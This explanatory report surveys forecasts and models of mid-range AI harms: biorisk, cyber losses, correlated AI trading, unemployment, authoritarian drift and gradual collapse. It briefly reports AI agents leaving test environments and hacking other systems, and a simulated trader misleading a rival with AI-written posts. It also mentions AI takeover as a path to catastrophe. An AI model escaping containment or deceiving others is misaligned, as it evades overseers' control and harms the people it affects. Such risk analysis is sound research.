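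AI could make outbreaks more frequent by helping more people make pathogens, or larger by helping skilled people make worse ones. It could also help health authorities notice outbreaks sooner.

### Forecasts of human-caused epidemics

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, published in July 2025, reports estimates by 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters of the probability of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. Participants also estimated this probability if language models had gained various capabilities, with and without certain safeguards. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* gives the experts' medians. The last column converts each median to a ten-year risk, assuming the annual risk stays constant.

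| Assumption | Risk in 2028 | Risk over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.3% | 3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments | 1.5% | 14% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% | 12% |
| The same influenza capability, with safeguards | 0.4% | 4% |

Under the safeguards, AI companies would keep their most capable models closed and stop users from getting around the models' restrictions, and the law would require firms that make synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. Experts thought these measures together would remove about nine-tenths of the extra risk from the influenza capability. The world would have to adopt all of them to get that reduction. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that define it), anyone can run the model without the developer's oversight.

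The 0.3% baseline already includes some chance that models would gain these capabilities, so it is not a forecast for a world without AI. For example, suppose an expert agreed with both medians (0.3% overall and 1.5% with the virology capability) and gave the capability a 10% chance of arriving in time. That expert would put the risk without it at 0.17%, since 0.1 × 1.5% + 0.9 × 0.17% is about 0.3%. The capability would then multiply the risk by about nine, rather than the five obtained by dividing one median by the other.

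### When models reached the capability early

Most survey participants expected AI to match top virologists only after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey, in a test that the Forecasting Research Institute ran with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. Models had probably also reached another capability covered by the survey, strong performance on long questions about biological threats.

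Taken literally, the experts' forecasts implied that the yearly risk was now about 1.5%. Parry, Williams and colleagues did not find such a jump in a later survey, described in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. They questioned 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists after o3's result. The respondents' median forecast for 2028 was again 0.3%, even though the question was slightly broader and also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage.

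The two panels had different members, so the comparison does not show that anyone changed their mind. AI companies had also added safeguards to some new models in 2025, which could have offset part of the danger. The first panel may also have expected a model that could beat virologists to be much more dangerous than the real one turned out to be. Only a repeat survey of the original experts could distinguish between these explanations.

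Parry and colleagues built their survey around a randomised trial by Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology. In the trial, 153 novices had eight weeks to complete three core laboratory tasks. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use language models from mid-2025, some without their usual biological safeguards.

| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
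|---|---|---|
| Median forecast of success, all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Actual success | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The actual rates correspond to about five successful people in one group and four in the other. These results rule out the 27% that forecasters expected, but the numbers are too small to rule out that the models nearly doubled the success rate. After seeing the results, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their estimate of the risk of an epidemic, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

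Forecasters underestimated how soon models would do well on a written test of laboratory knowledge, but overestimated how much models would help beginners with hands-on laboratory work. A written test may therefore be a poor guide to the risk from novices, although it could be a better guide to how much models would help a trained biologist.

The trial's result is also quickly going out of date. Forecasters expected 11% of novices with language models to succeed in a repeat of the trial in 2030. They put the yearly risk at 0.7% if a future trial found that 25% succeeded with models and 5% without. Other studies have had mixed results. Bengio and colleagues cite a developer's study in which models without safeguards substantially helped people with harmless stand-ins for the steps in acquiring a biological weapon, while earlier studies had found little or no effect.

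Judging by history, even the baseline may be too low. Many virologists think that a laboratory accident or a vaccine trial started the 1977 influenza pandemic, which killed roughly 700,000 people. One such event in the 80 years since 1945 gives a rate of just over 1% a year, about four times the median forecast. However, that rate is based on a single event, and laboratories have become safer since the 1970s. The forecasters also disagreed widely, with the middle half of the second panel's initial answers ranging from 0.005% to 1%.

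### How a computer failure spreads

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to computers running Windows. Microsoft estimated that the update crashed 8.5 million of them, less than 1% of all Windows machines. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the computers by hand. Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights, and researchers who monitored 2,232 American hospitals detected disruption at 759. Insurance analysts at Parametrix estimated that the largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, had direct losses of $5.4 billion.

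The outage involved no attacker, and nobody has blamed AI for it. It is a useful reference because people measured it, and because an AI agent that writes and installs software could make the same kind of mistake.

Shared software made the outage large. Suppose a region has 100 hospitals, each with a 1% chance of losing its computers in a given year. On average, one hospital will fail each year, whether or not they share a supplier. If the failures are independent, the chance that ten or more fail in the same year is less than one in a million. If all 100 depend on one supplier and fail together, the chance that they all fail in a given year is 1%, and patients would then have no other hospital in the region to go to.

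Repair time determines how long the harm lasts. CrowdStrike's customers had to remove a file from undamaged machines. Physical damage takes much longer to fix, and a power company may wait a year or more for a large new transformer. Shops and hospitals can manage for a few hours with paper records and backup generators, but generators need fuel deliveries, and fuel stations need electricity and working payment systems.

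A cyberattack can disrupt payments without cutting power. A 2024 attack on Change Healthcare, which processes medical claims, left many American hospitals and pharmacies struggling for weeks to get paid. The attack cost Change Healthcare's parent company, UnitedHealth, about $3 billion.

Deaths from cyberattacks are hard to identify because the victims were already ill. Health economists at the University of Minnesota estimated that ransomware attacks killed between 42 and 67 older or disabled hospital patients in the United States from 2016 to 2021. That range includes the 50-death threshold for an intermediate catastrophe, but the deaths came from many attacks.

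Insurers need to consider events larger than any that have happened. In 2015, the insurance market Lloyd's of London and the University of Cambridge published a scenario in which a cyberattack disables 50 generators and leaves 93 million people in the north-eastern United States without power. In 2023, they published another, about an attack on a major payments system. Insurers use such scenarios, which are not forecasts, to check whether they could pay the claims.

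| Event | Cost | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike outage, 2024 | $5.4 billion, large US companies only | None confirmed |
| Texas winter storm and blackout, 2021 | $80 billion to $130 billion | At least 246 |
| Lloyd's blackout scenario | $243 billion, or over $1 trillion in the worst version | Some, but no total given |
| Lloyd's payments scenario | $3.5 trillion over five years | Not estimated |

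A repeat of the CrowdStrike outage would cost about an eighteenth of the $100 billion threshold in LEAP's question, while both Lloyd's scenarios would exceed it. The payments figure is an average over three versions of the attack, with costs ranging from $2.2 trillion to $16 trillion, so it depends heavily on how likely the worst version is.

The Texas blackout, caused by cold weather, gives a rough idea of how many people a cyberattack on the power supply might kill. About 12 million people lost electricity, some for days, and the storm killed 246 people, most of them through cold. At the same rate, a blackout that hit 93 million people would kill about 2,000. It would need to be about 50 times as deadly to reach the middle band, which could happen if it lasted for weeks and cut off water and medical care. Most cyber disasters that qualify as intermediate catastrophes will probably do so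 because of their cost, whereas death tolls are the greater concern for epidemics.

### From benchmark scores to expected losses

Benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models, measure what a model can do but not how much harm follows. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, tried to connect the two. They built nine models of cyber risk, from amateurs sending fraudulent emails to governments stealing secrets. Each one estimates a yearly loss:

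expected loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The researchers first chose a type of attacker, target and attack, and estimated all four quantities for a world in which AI gave attackers no significant help. They used records that mostly predate attackers' widespread use of AI, and a cybersecurity expert checked each model.

They then divided the attack into stages using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' objectives. The chance of success is the product of the stages' probabilities, each conditional on the earlier stages succeeding.

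Next, the researchers linked each quantity to one of two benchmarks. Cybench contains 40 puzzles from security competitions, and BountyBench contains 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. The researchers ranked the tasks by difficulty and asked experts how each quantity would change if attackers had a model that could solve every task up to a certain level. The experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence in that range, then discussed and revised their answers.

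Finally, a computer drew a value for each quantity from one expert's ranges, multiplied the values, and repeated this many times with different experts. This produced a distribution of possible losses as well as an average.

An invented example shows how small changes build up. Suppose an attack has four stages, and AI raises the chance of success from 40% to 50% at the third stage and from 50% to 60% at each of the others.

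| Quantity | Without AI | With AI | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 120 | 1.2 |
| Attempts per group each year | 20 | 25 | 1.25 |
| Chance of success | 5% | 10.8% | 2.16 |
| Damage per success | $500,000 | $600,000 | 1.2 |
| Expected yearly loss | $50 million | $194 million | 3.9 |

The expected loss almost quadruples, even though no stage or quantity other than the overall chance of success rises by more than 25%. Errors in the experts' estimates compound in the same way.

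Murray and colleagues found that the best AI of late 2025 increased the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios, and that an AI able to solve every benchmark task would increase it much further. They advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, with good reason. Only nine of the 43 experts they approached took part, and those nine assessed a single scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, which required up to 50 estimates from each expert. One expert gave a value that was a third of the no-AI figure, apparently because they had overlooked that figure.

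For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used a language model to simulate five different security experts. They also tested the model on the ransomware scenario, where its probabilities were close to the human experts', but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were sometimes more than ten times the model's.

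The method also assumes that attackers have full use of the AI, without safeguards, and that defences stay the same. In reality, criminals launch more attacks when attacks pay well, and companies spend more on security after heavy losses. Experts might account for these responses if researchers asked them to forecast total losses instead. But a single total would not show which stage of an attack AI helps most, and defenders need to know that to decide what to protect.

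A larger problem for forecasting catastrophes is that an expected loss does not distinguish 1,000 thefts of $1 million a year from a 1% annual chance of a $100 billion disaster, since both average $1 billion a year. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) note in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that published estimates of AI risk tend to neglect how one event's probability depends on another's. That dependence determines the chance of a disaster, as the example of the 100 hospitals shows.

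Total yearly losses also don't show whether any single incident would reach a legal threshold. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) estimates whether releasing a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview would add more than $1 billion a year to cyber losses. It uses baselines of $100 billion, $500 billion and $1 trillion in yearly losses, and a 0.1% rise from the largest would add $1 billion. California's law sets its $1 billion threshold for a single incident, so a model could add more than $1 billion a year through many smaller incidents without contributing to a catastrophe as the law defines it.

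### Forecasts of cybercrime losses

LEAP's experts predicted total losses from cyber-enabled crime reported to the FBI, a figure the US government already publishes. Reported losses were $10.3 billion in 2022 and nearly $21 billion in 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute gives the median expert's forecasts of these losses under slow and rapid AI progress.

| Year | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
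|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion |
| 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion |
| 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

Losses in 2031 would be 52% higher with rapid progress than with slow progress, but both forecasts imply slower growth than in recent years. Reported losses grew by about 27% a year from 2022 to 2025, while the forecasts imply growth of 22% a year with rapid progress and 14% with slow progress. If the recent trend continued, losses would reach about $87 billion in 2031. That is close to $93 billion, the level experts thought losses had a one-in-four chance of reaching with rapid progress. The experts may expect banks and the police to get better at stopping fraud, or they may have paid too little attention to the trend.

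Many respondents expected AI-enabled deception, such as faked voices and personalised messages, to drive the increase. Such a rise in fraud would harm many thousands of people separately, so the forecast is weak evidence about the chance of a single event such as a blackout or a failure of hospital computers. The forecast is still useful for building a track record, because the FBI publishes a new figure every year.

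### Whether AI helps defenders as much as attackers

An AI that can find flaws in a program can help the program's owner fix them before criminals use them. Defenders also have some advantages over attackers, since they can examine and test their own code before release. In a US government competition that Bengio and colleagues describe, one AI system found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in real software.

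After a flaw is found, however, AI could speed up attackers' and defenders' coding equally and still leave defenders much worse off, because defenders must also install their fixes. Suppose both sides learn of a flaw on the same day. Attackers need 30 days to exploit it, while defenders need 10 days to write a fix and another 30 to install it everywhere, so systems are exposed for 10 days. If AI makes both sides' coding ten times faster but does not speed up installation, attackers need three days and defenders need 31, so the exposure grows to 28 days. To eliminate it, defenders would also have to cut installation to two days.

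Hospitals and water companies are often slow to install fixes because they run old equipment that they cannot easily switch off. Bengio and colleagues add that defenders in critical sectors need assurance that an AI tool is reliable, while attackers can use whatever works. Installing updates faster is also risky, as when a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed millions of machines in 2024. Companies can reduce that risk by updating a small share of their computers first, but the rest then stay exposed for longer.

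In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026). Their letter also said that AI was helping defenders fix weaknesses that had built up over years (Insurance Journal, *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve*, 2026). Some signatories sell AI for this purpose, so they have a commercial interest in the advice.

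There is little evidence on whether attackers or defenders are winning. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues were unsure whether AI had increased the overall scale and severity of cyberattacks, because a rise in recorded attacks could also reflect better detection. Parts of their assessment are already out of date. They knew of no fully autonomous attack outside a laboratory, but AI agents have since left test environments and hacked other systems. They also wrote that AI lacked the precise numerical reasoning needed to break encryption.

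By July, researchers at Anthropic had used Mythos Preview to find better attacks on two cryptographic methods (Anthropic, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, 2026). One was a proposed digital signature scheme and the other was a deliberately weakened version of a widely used cipher, so no system in use was at risk. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), saw the timing as an opportunity because the world was already replacing its older cryptography, and AI could expose weak replacements before everyone depended on them.

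On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, working separately with unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and restricted access to the details. They said there was no immediate threat to the public and that the weaknesses did not affect the US government's standards for post-quantum cryptography, which uses different mathematics to resist attacks by future quantum computers.

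Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency had told operators of national security systems to move to those standards faster. It warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later (quoted in Tsai 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). British officials also saw no immediate threat, but researchers expect the attacks to improve (Otto 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*).

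Cryptography is an extreme case of shared software. Banks, hospitals and software companies use the same few methods to keep data private and to prove who they are, so a practical attack on one method could affect all of them at once. This time, defenders seem to have found the weaknesses first, which supports the case that AI can help them. But defenders still have to replace the old methods everywhere. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their systems to new methods in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. A small hospital with old equipment will find the change much harder, and new cryptography cannot protect data that someone has already copied.

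The final step in defending against epidemics is even slower. In January 2020, Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine within two days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence, but American regulators did not authorise it until December. An AI that designed vaccines instantly would have saved only two days. To save months, it would have to speed up trials and manufacturing, or help health authorities contain the outbreak while people waited for a vaccine.

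## Partial breakdown of economies and institutions

In a partial breakdown, an economy or a state stops providing many people with some basic functions, such as payments, employment, courts, elections and public order, but can later restore them. People can lose their wages, savings or vote even if nearly everyone survives. Describing such a crisis requires knowing which functions failed, what share of people lost them and how long recovery took.

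| Crisis | Functions lost | People affected | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Great Depression | Employment, many banks | About a quarter of workers at the worst point, in 1933 | About a decade |
| India's Emergency, 1975–77 | National elections, a free press, protection from arbitrary arrest | The whole country | 21 months |
| Albania, 1997 | Public order, savings | Much of the country | About half a year for order |
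| Greece, 2015 | Bank withdrawals and transfers | Most of the country | Three weeks for banks to reopen, four years for the last limits to end |

None of these crises involved AI, but they show why death tolls are a poor measure of breakdown. Life expectancy in the United States rose between 1929 and 1933. About 2,000 people died when the Albanian state nearly collapsed, which puts that crisis in the lower band. Dollar losses are a much better measure of the Depression, but they cannot measure the harm of a cancelled election. Chin's broader definition of catastrophic risk includes severe disruption to the global political and social order as well as several million deaths.

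Multiplying the number of people affected by the number of days loses information about how long a disruption lasts. A card outage that affects 70 million people for one day and one that affects a million people for 70 days both come to 70 million person-days. Most people can get through a day with cash, but a 70-day outage would close many shops for good.

### When similar AI systems lend and trade

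AI could cause a lending crisis without any one bank being reckless. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) describes a scenario in which many banks build their credit models from the same open-source components or data. If these had an unnoticed flaw, the banks would all underestimate the same risk and lend too much to the same kinds of borrower. When those borrowers defaulted, the banks would all lose money and cut lending at the same time, so even sound businesses would struggle to borrow. The Bank compares this with 2008, when lenders collectively mispriced risk during a debt bubble.

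Markets could fall even faster. Suppose a fund with $10 million of capital borrows $90 million to buy $100 million of bonds, and its lenders let it hold up to ten times its capital. If bond prices fall by 2%, its bonds are worth $98 million and its capital shrinks to $8 million. It can now hold only $80 million of bonds, so it has to sell $18 million. One fund can usually find buyers, but if hundreds of funds have bought the same bonds on similar AI advice, they all have to sell at once, which lowers the price again and forces more sales.

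Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, tested whether AI traders behave alike. They gave seven language models 64 market scenarios. For each model, they separated the trading that responded to the gap between an asset's price and its true value from the remainder, which might reflect a liking for rising prices or a particular reading of the news. Independent remainders cancel out in a large market, but correlated ones do not:

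variance of the average remainder = (1 − ρ)σ² ÷ N + ρσ²

Here N is the number of traders, σ² is the variance of one trader's remainder and ρ is the average correlation between traders. As N grows, the first term shrinks towards zero and the second stays the same. In the experiment, σ² was 0.021 and ρσ² was 0.010, so ρ was about 0.5. With 100 traders, the variance would be about 0.0101, compared with 0.0002 if they were independent.

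Correlations were higher between more capable models, and it made no significant difference whether the same company had built both. This is weak evidence because it covers only seven models, but it suggests that banks might not become much more diverse by buying from different suppliers.

Ross and colleagues then simulated a market for a single asset. When the information was accurate, adding AI traders brought prices closer to the true value. When every trader read the same false commentary, which claimed that the asset's stated value was 25% to 30% too high, pricing errors in an all-AI market reached five to seven times the baseline. The commentary also told the models to trade on the lower value, so the test partly measured whether they followed instructions. A real market would include people and rival AI systems reading other news.

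Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, found what looks like the opposite. They repeated an experiment in which 32 finance professionals had received private clues about an asset's value and could also see earlier trades. Four AI models, now outdated, followed their own clues 61% to 97% of the time, compared with 46% to 51% for the professionals. Both results can be true, because this experiment tested whether traders copy each other, and traders who ignore each other will still sell together if they interpret the same news in the same way.

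*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of the research, reports that nobody has tested which kind of behaviour is more common in live markets. It also describes a simulation in which a trading program learned to mislead a rival through AI-written social media posts, raising its own profit by about 50%. The Bank of England worries that trading systems could learn to profit from market stress and so help to cause it.

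So far, limited adoption has kept the danger down. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, reported in *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) that banks remain cautious about using AI for core financial decisions. In the speech *Agents of change* (2026), Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly. In this kind of crisis, exchanges can halt trading, and central banks can lend to sound institutions within days, as they did in 2008 and 2020.

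### A fall in AI companies' shares

Shares in AI companies could fall sharply even if every AI system worked as intended and did no harm. Investors might sell because they doubt that spending on AI will pay off, or because they fear that companies have borrowed too much to build data centres.

A fall like this could still grow into a crisis. Breeden said that technology companies had so far paid for most AI infrastructure with their own cash and equity, but that borrowing was rising rapidly. As a result, she said, a drop in AI-related asset prices could do more damage than before. Mass defaults would resemble the end of a railway boom, when investors lose money because they expected too much from a technology.

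A crash caused by the bursting of an AI bubble would count as caused by AI under a loose definition, because the bubble could not exist without AI. A forecasting question about harm from what AI systems do should therefore exclude such crashes explicitly. Including both kinds of harm in one question would also obscure what forecasters believe about AI, because investors lose money if AI earns less than they hoped, while mass unemployment is more likely if AI works very well.

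### Job losses that outpace policy

An economy can fall into recession even if it can still produce as much as before, when income moves from people who spend most of it to people who save more. In a simple example, a country has an income of 100, with 60 going to workers as wages and 40 to owners as profits. AI replaces a tenth of the workers, and 6 moves from wages to profits. If workers spend 90% of any change in their income and owners spend 40%, total spending falls by 6 × (0.9 − 0.4) = 3. Shops and builders then lay off people whose jobs AI could not do.

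The budget also worsens. If the government taxes wages at 30% and profits at 15%, it loses 6 × 0.15 = 0.9 in revenue. Unemployment benefits worth half the lost wages cost another 3, for a total of 3.9. But those benefits restore 3 × 0.9 = 2.7 of spending, nearly all of what the economy lost. The depth of the recession therefore depends largely on how soon the government acts and whether it can borrow.

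Governments can act quickly in an obvious emergency. The US Congress passed about $2 trillion in pandemic aid in March 2020, before unemployment peaked at nearly 15% in April. If AI raised unemployment by a quarter of a percentage point a month, it would reach the same level in about four years, but no single month would force politicians to respond. They might also spend those years disagreeing about whether AI was the cause.

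Temporary borrowing would not be enough if the jobs never came back. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes a hypothetical 2040 in which automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. In the simple example, replacing 40% of workers would worsen the budget by 15.6 every year. As a share of the economy, that is slightly more than the US federal deficit in 2020. The country could afford this by taxing companies' much larger profits, since its potential income has not fallen, but in Kasirzadeh's scenario companies resist the taxes.

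There are good reasons to expect less severe job losses. Bales (2025) notes in *A polycrisis threat model for AI* that higher productivity could increase demand for work that AI cannot do, and that AI could create new kinds of jobs, as computers did. Even so, unemployment could rise temporarily while workers learn new skills. Poorer countries that rely on foreign demand for their labour could suffer most, and many of them cannot borrow cheaply. Job losses could also set off the lending crisis described above, because people without wages miss loan payments.

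### AI tools that help governments escape elections

An unpopular government needs many people's help to stay in power without winning fair elections. Police have to find the organisers of protests, censors have to read what people write, and soldiers have to obey. AI can do some of this work, which leaves fewer people who might refuse. Bales describes how facial recognition makes video surveillance useful on a previously impossible scale, and how AI can infer private facts from public posts. AI can also write propaganda tailored to each reader.

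A democracy can end without a coup. The Science Council of Japan (2026) notes that, in recent cases, elected leaders have often eroded democratic institutions. A government might monitor opposition politicians, use what it learns to prosecute a few of them, and frighten others into silence while holding elections on schedule. The country could lose much of its political freedom and still count as a democracy.

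Elected governments have already misused surveillance. Kasirzadeh cites phone hacking against opposition politicians in Greece and the use of Pegasus spyware against civil society in Poland. But spying did not keep Poland's ruling party in power after the 2023 election. The evidence on deception is also mixed. Bales finds AI-written disinformation about as persuasive as human writing, but thinks disinformation campaigns have probably had little effect on election results so far.

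### LEAP's forecast about authoritarian governments

In LEAP's May and June 2026 survey, experts and superforecasters predicted how many of the ten largest economies the Economist Intelligence Unit (EIU) would classify as authoritarian in 2040. Two of them, China and Russia, are classified that way now. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert and superforecaster expected little change when the question did not specify a scenario. For a scenario with rapid AI progress, the median expert gave a roughly 25% chance of four or more authoritarian economies and a 5% chance of five or more.

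Four would mean that two of the other eight countries (the United States, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom, India, France, Italy and Canada) had become authoritarian. These eight are the democracies among the ten largest economies. The institute calls them the eight largest democracies, although Brazil and Indonesia each have more people than six of them.

If each of the eight had an independent 12% chance of becoming authoritarian, the chance that at least two would do so is about 25%, and the chance of at least three is about 6%. The experts' answers are close to both figures, which is surprising. A technology that helped one government escape elections would probably help others too, so several failures together should be more likely than if the chances were independent. The 25% applies only if progress is rapid. If rapid progress has a one-in-four chance, as the experts' other answers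 suggest, this scenario adds about six percentage points to the overall probability.

The eight countries would have to become much less democratic to count as authoritarian on the EIU's index. According to Surf Wiki, the index combines answers to 60 questions about elections, civil liberties, government, participation and political culture, most of them experts' judgements. Countries score from 0 to 10 and count as authoritarian at 4 or below. None of the eight scored below 7 in 2024, so each would have to lose at least three points. Hungary still scored about 6.5 that year, after its government had spent 14 years weakening the courts and the press. The experts who made the forecasts may think AI could destroy democracies much faster than that, or they may not have checked how low the threshold is.

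The count would therefore stay the same if a severe partial breakdown took a country from 8 to 5. It could also rise without any democracy failing if the question uses the ten largest economies of 2040 and another authoritarian country has joined them.

Democracy indexes can give different impressions. The EIU's *Democracy Index 2025* (2026) found that democracy had stabilised after eight years of decline. The V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026), which covers the same year, has a section headed "Democratic Gains Since 1978 Eradicated". Both can be right, since the first describes a change over one year and the second a level that took decades to reach. But V-Dem's data, as cited in the International Liberty Institute's *Democracy Erosion Study* (2026), also place the United States and the United Kingdom among the countries moving towards autocracy. A forecaster who expects democracy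 to erode should check which index will be used to resolve the forecast.

### How smaller harms might add up to collapse

Kasirzadeh argues that AI could destroy civilisation without any single decisive event. On this accumulative account, many ordinary AI systems each cause limited harm, and the harms spread between the economy, politics and the military. As they build up, society becomes less resilient, until a modest shock causes irreversible failures that spread from one system to the next. Most writing about existential risk instead imagines a superintelligent system that suddenly takes over.

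Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040, after years of AI-driven manipulation, surveillance, job losses and cybercrime. An AI-driven cyberattack cuts power on three continents. Markets crash, riots begin, and people who no longer trust any source of news cannot agree on what happened. Governments are too busy at home to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. The scenario shows how these harms might combine, but its trigger, a simultaneous blackout on three continents, would be a catastrophe even in a healthy society.

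Bales separates a similar argument, the polycrisis model, into three claims: AI will cause several kinds of harm, these harms together will be much worse than the sum of their separate effects, and the result will be an existential catastrophe. Bales argues only that each claim is plausible enough to investigate.

The claim about interaction is the core of the model, and Bales gives four ways in which one harm could make society worse at handling others:

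- Inequality and unemployment could cause unrest that weakens the state.
- Repeated emergencies could use up money, staff and attention, as COVID-19 did in British hospitals.
- Rich people could protect themselves from the damage and so have less reason to fix it.
- Disinformation could stop people from agreeing on what the problem is.

The Financial Stability Board (FSB, 2026) raised a version of this claim after a meeting in June 2026, reporting particular concern that a combination of shocks could trigger several weaknesses in the financial system at once. But harms can also offset each other. Bales acknowledges that a dramatic accident might lead to better regulation, and that AI could make governments more capable, but sets these effects aside to focus on what could go wrong. The argument therefore shows how a polycrisis could happen, but not how likely one is.

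Kasirzadeh calls for simulations to test the accumulative account. Even a very simple one shows how falling resilience could make a small shock dangerous. Suppose that each year AI adds a fixed amount of damage to society, and society repairs a share of the existing damage. That share is 50% when there is almost no damage, and falls by half a percentage point for every point of damage.

| New damage each year | Level at which damage settles | Sudden shock that makes damage grow without limit |
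|---|---|---|
| 8 | 20 | More than 60 |
| 10 | 28 | More than 45 |
| 12 | 40 | More than 20 |
| 13 | Never settles | None needed |

When new damage rises from 8 to 12 a year, society looks only somewhat worse off, but a shock a third as large as the original is enough to start a collapse. This supports the premise that a weakened society can fail after a modest shock. The numbers are invented, and nobody has measured how quickly real societies lose their ability to repair themselves.

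### Whether such a collapse would be irreversible

In the same model, collapse becomes permanent only if damage reaches 100, where the ability to repair is zero. If damage reached 80 and AI then stopped adding to it, society would still repair a tenth of the damage in the following year, and recovery would speed up from there. The model has a point of no return because of its repair rule. The accumulative account also needs a reason, beyond interacting harms, falling resilience and a spreading crisis, to think that a real society could reach such a point.

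Albania went through a similar sequence in 1997. About two-thirds of the population had put money into pyramid schemes, and when these failed, protests turned into an armed revolt. Police and soldiers deserted, and the government lost control of much of the country. Albanians elected a new government within about six months, and the economy grew again the next year. The collapse of public order after a financial shock in a weak state fits the accumulative account, but the damage was not permanent.

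Albania also had outside help, including an Italian-led force of several thousand troops. West Germany and Japan rebuilt after 1945 with American aid. After the palace societies of Bronze Age Greece collapsed around 1200 BC, most of Greece had no writing for about 400 years, until the Greeks adapted the Phoenician alphabet. In a worldwide collapse, a country might have no healthy neighbour to help it recover.

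Kasirzadeh makes a related reply to the objection that past civilisations recovered, arguing that the modern world is far more connected, so a local crisis can quickly become global, as COVID-19 did. This explains how a crisis could spread to every country, but not why they would all fail to recover. COVID-19 is also evidence of resilience, since world output fell by about 3% in 2020 and passed its earlier level in 2021. investingLive (2026) summarises an April speech in which Breeden credited post-2008 reforms, especially banks' larger reserves of capital and cash, for much of the financial system's stability through the pandemic, wars and energy crises since.

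A lasting dictatorship is a more plausible way for the damage to become permanent. Bales lists it as one of three ways a polycrisis could become existential, along with a gradual loss of control to competing AI systems and an AI takeover. Almost everyone has a reason to rebuild after blackouts and bank failures, but a dictator has a reason to prevent political recovery and might have AI tools to do it.

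Some past recoveries from authoritarian rule depended on weaknesses that AI could reduce. Indira Gandhi ended India's Emergency by calling an election in 1977 and losing it. She might not have called it if she had had better information about public opinion. Junior army officers overthrew Portugal's dictatorship in 1974, and constant surveillance might have exposed their plot. Other recoveries began in ways that would still be possible. Spain became a democracy after Francisco Franco died, and rulers with AI will still die. Foreign armies removed the governments of Nazi Germany and imperial Japan, and they could do the same to another regime as long as some powerful countries stay free.

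The premises therefore support the conclusion that a severe crisis could occur and last for years, and that a smaller trigger would be more dangerous than otherwise. Concluding that the crisis would be irreversible also requires showing that it would reach every country that could help, or that someone would gain the power to block recovery indefinitely.

### Forecasting questions about slow processes

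A slow breakdown has no obvious date on which it happens. If trust in courts falls a little each year for 20 years, no year contains an event to forecast, and laws that require a single incident would not count it either. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that people may be unable to track such gradual effects at all, and replies that this is a reason to build better monitoring. Forecasters could still make progress by asking about particular functions, with a share of people and a length of time in every question. For example:

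- Will unemployment in any G7 country average more than 15% over a full calendar year before 2036?
- Will banks in any G20 country limit most customers' cash withdrawals for at least 30 days in a row before 2036?
- Will any of the eight democracies in LEAP's question postpone a national election by more than a year before 2036?

Questions that use an index should name the edition that will be used to resolve them, because publishers can revise old scores or change their methods. They should also name a backup index in case the first is discontinued. Organisers can find out how long forecasters expect a crisis to last by asking the same question for durations of one month, one year and ten years, which would give an exceedance curve for duration. They can't resolve a question about whether a collapse is permanent, but they can ask how likely unemployment is to return to its old level within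 five years of a crisis.

Forecasts could also help test the claim that crises interact. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance to a banking crisis, 10% to mass unemployment and 5% to both. If the two were independent, the chance of both would be only 1%. This forecaster may think that one crisis would help cause the other, or that rapid AI progress would cause both separately. Asking for the same probabilities assuming rapid AI progress would help distinguish these explanations.

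## Why the middle range gets less attention

Lawmakers, AI companies and forecasters pay some attention to disasters short of extinction, so any neglect affects only part of the range. American state laws and company safety frameworks set their thresholds for catastrophe between about 50 deaths and several thousand, and LEAP, AIRO and the Delphi study all included questions about harm smaller than the death of a tenth of humanity.

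### Which disasters forecasters cover least

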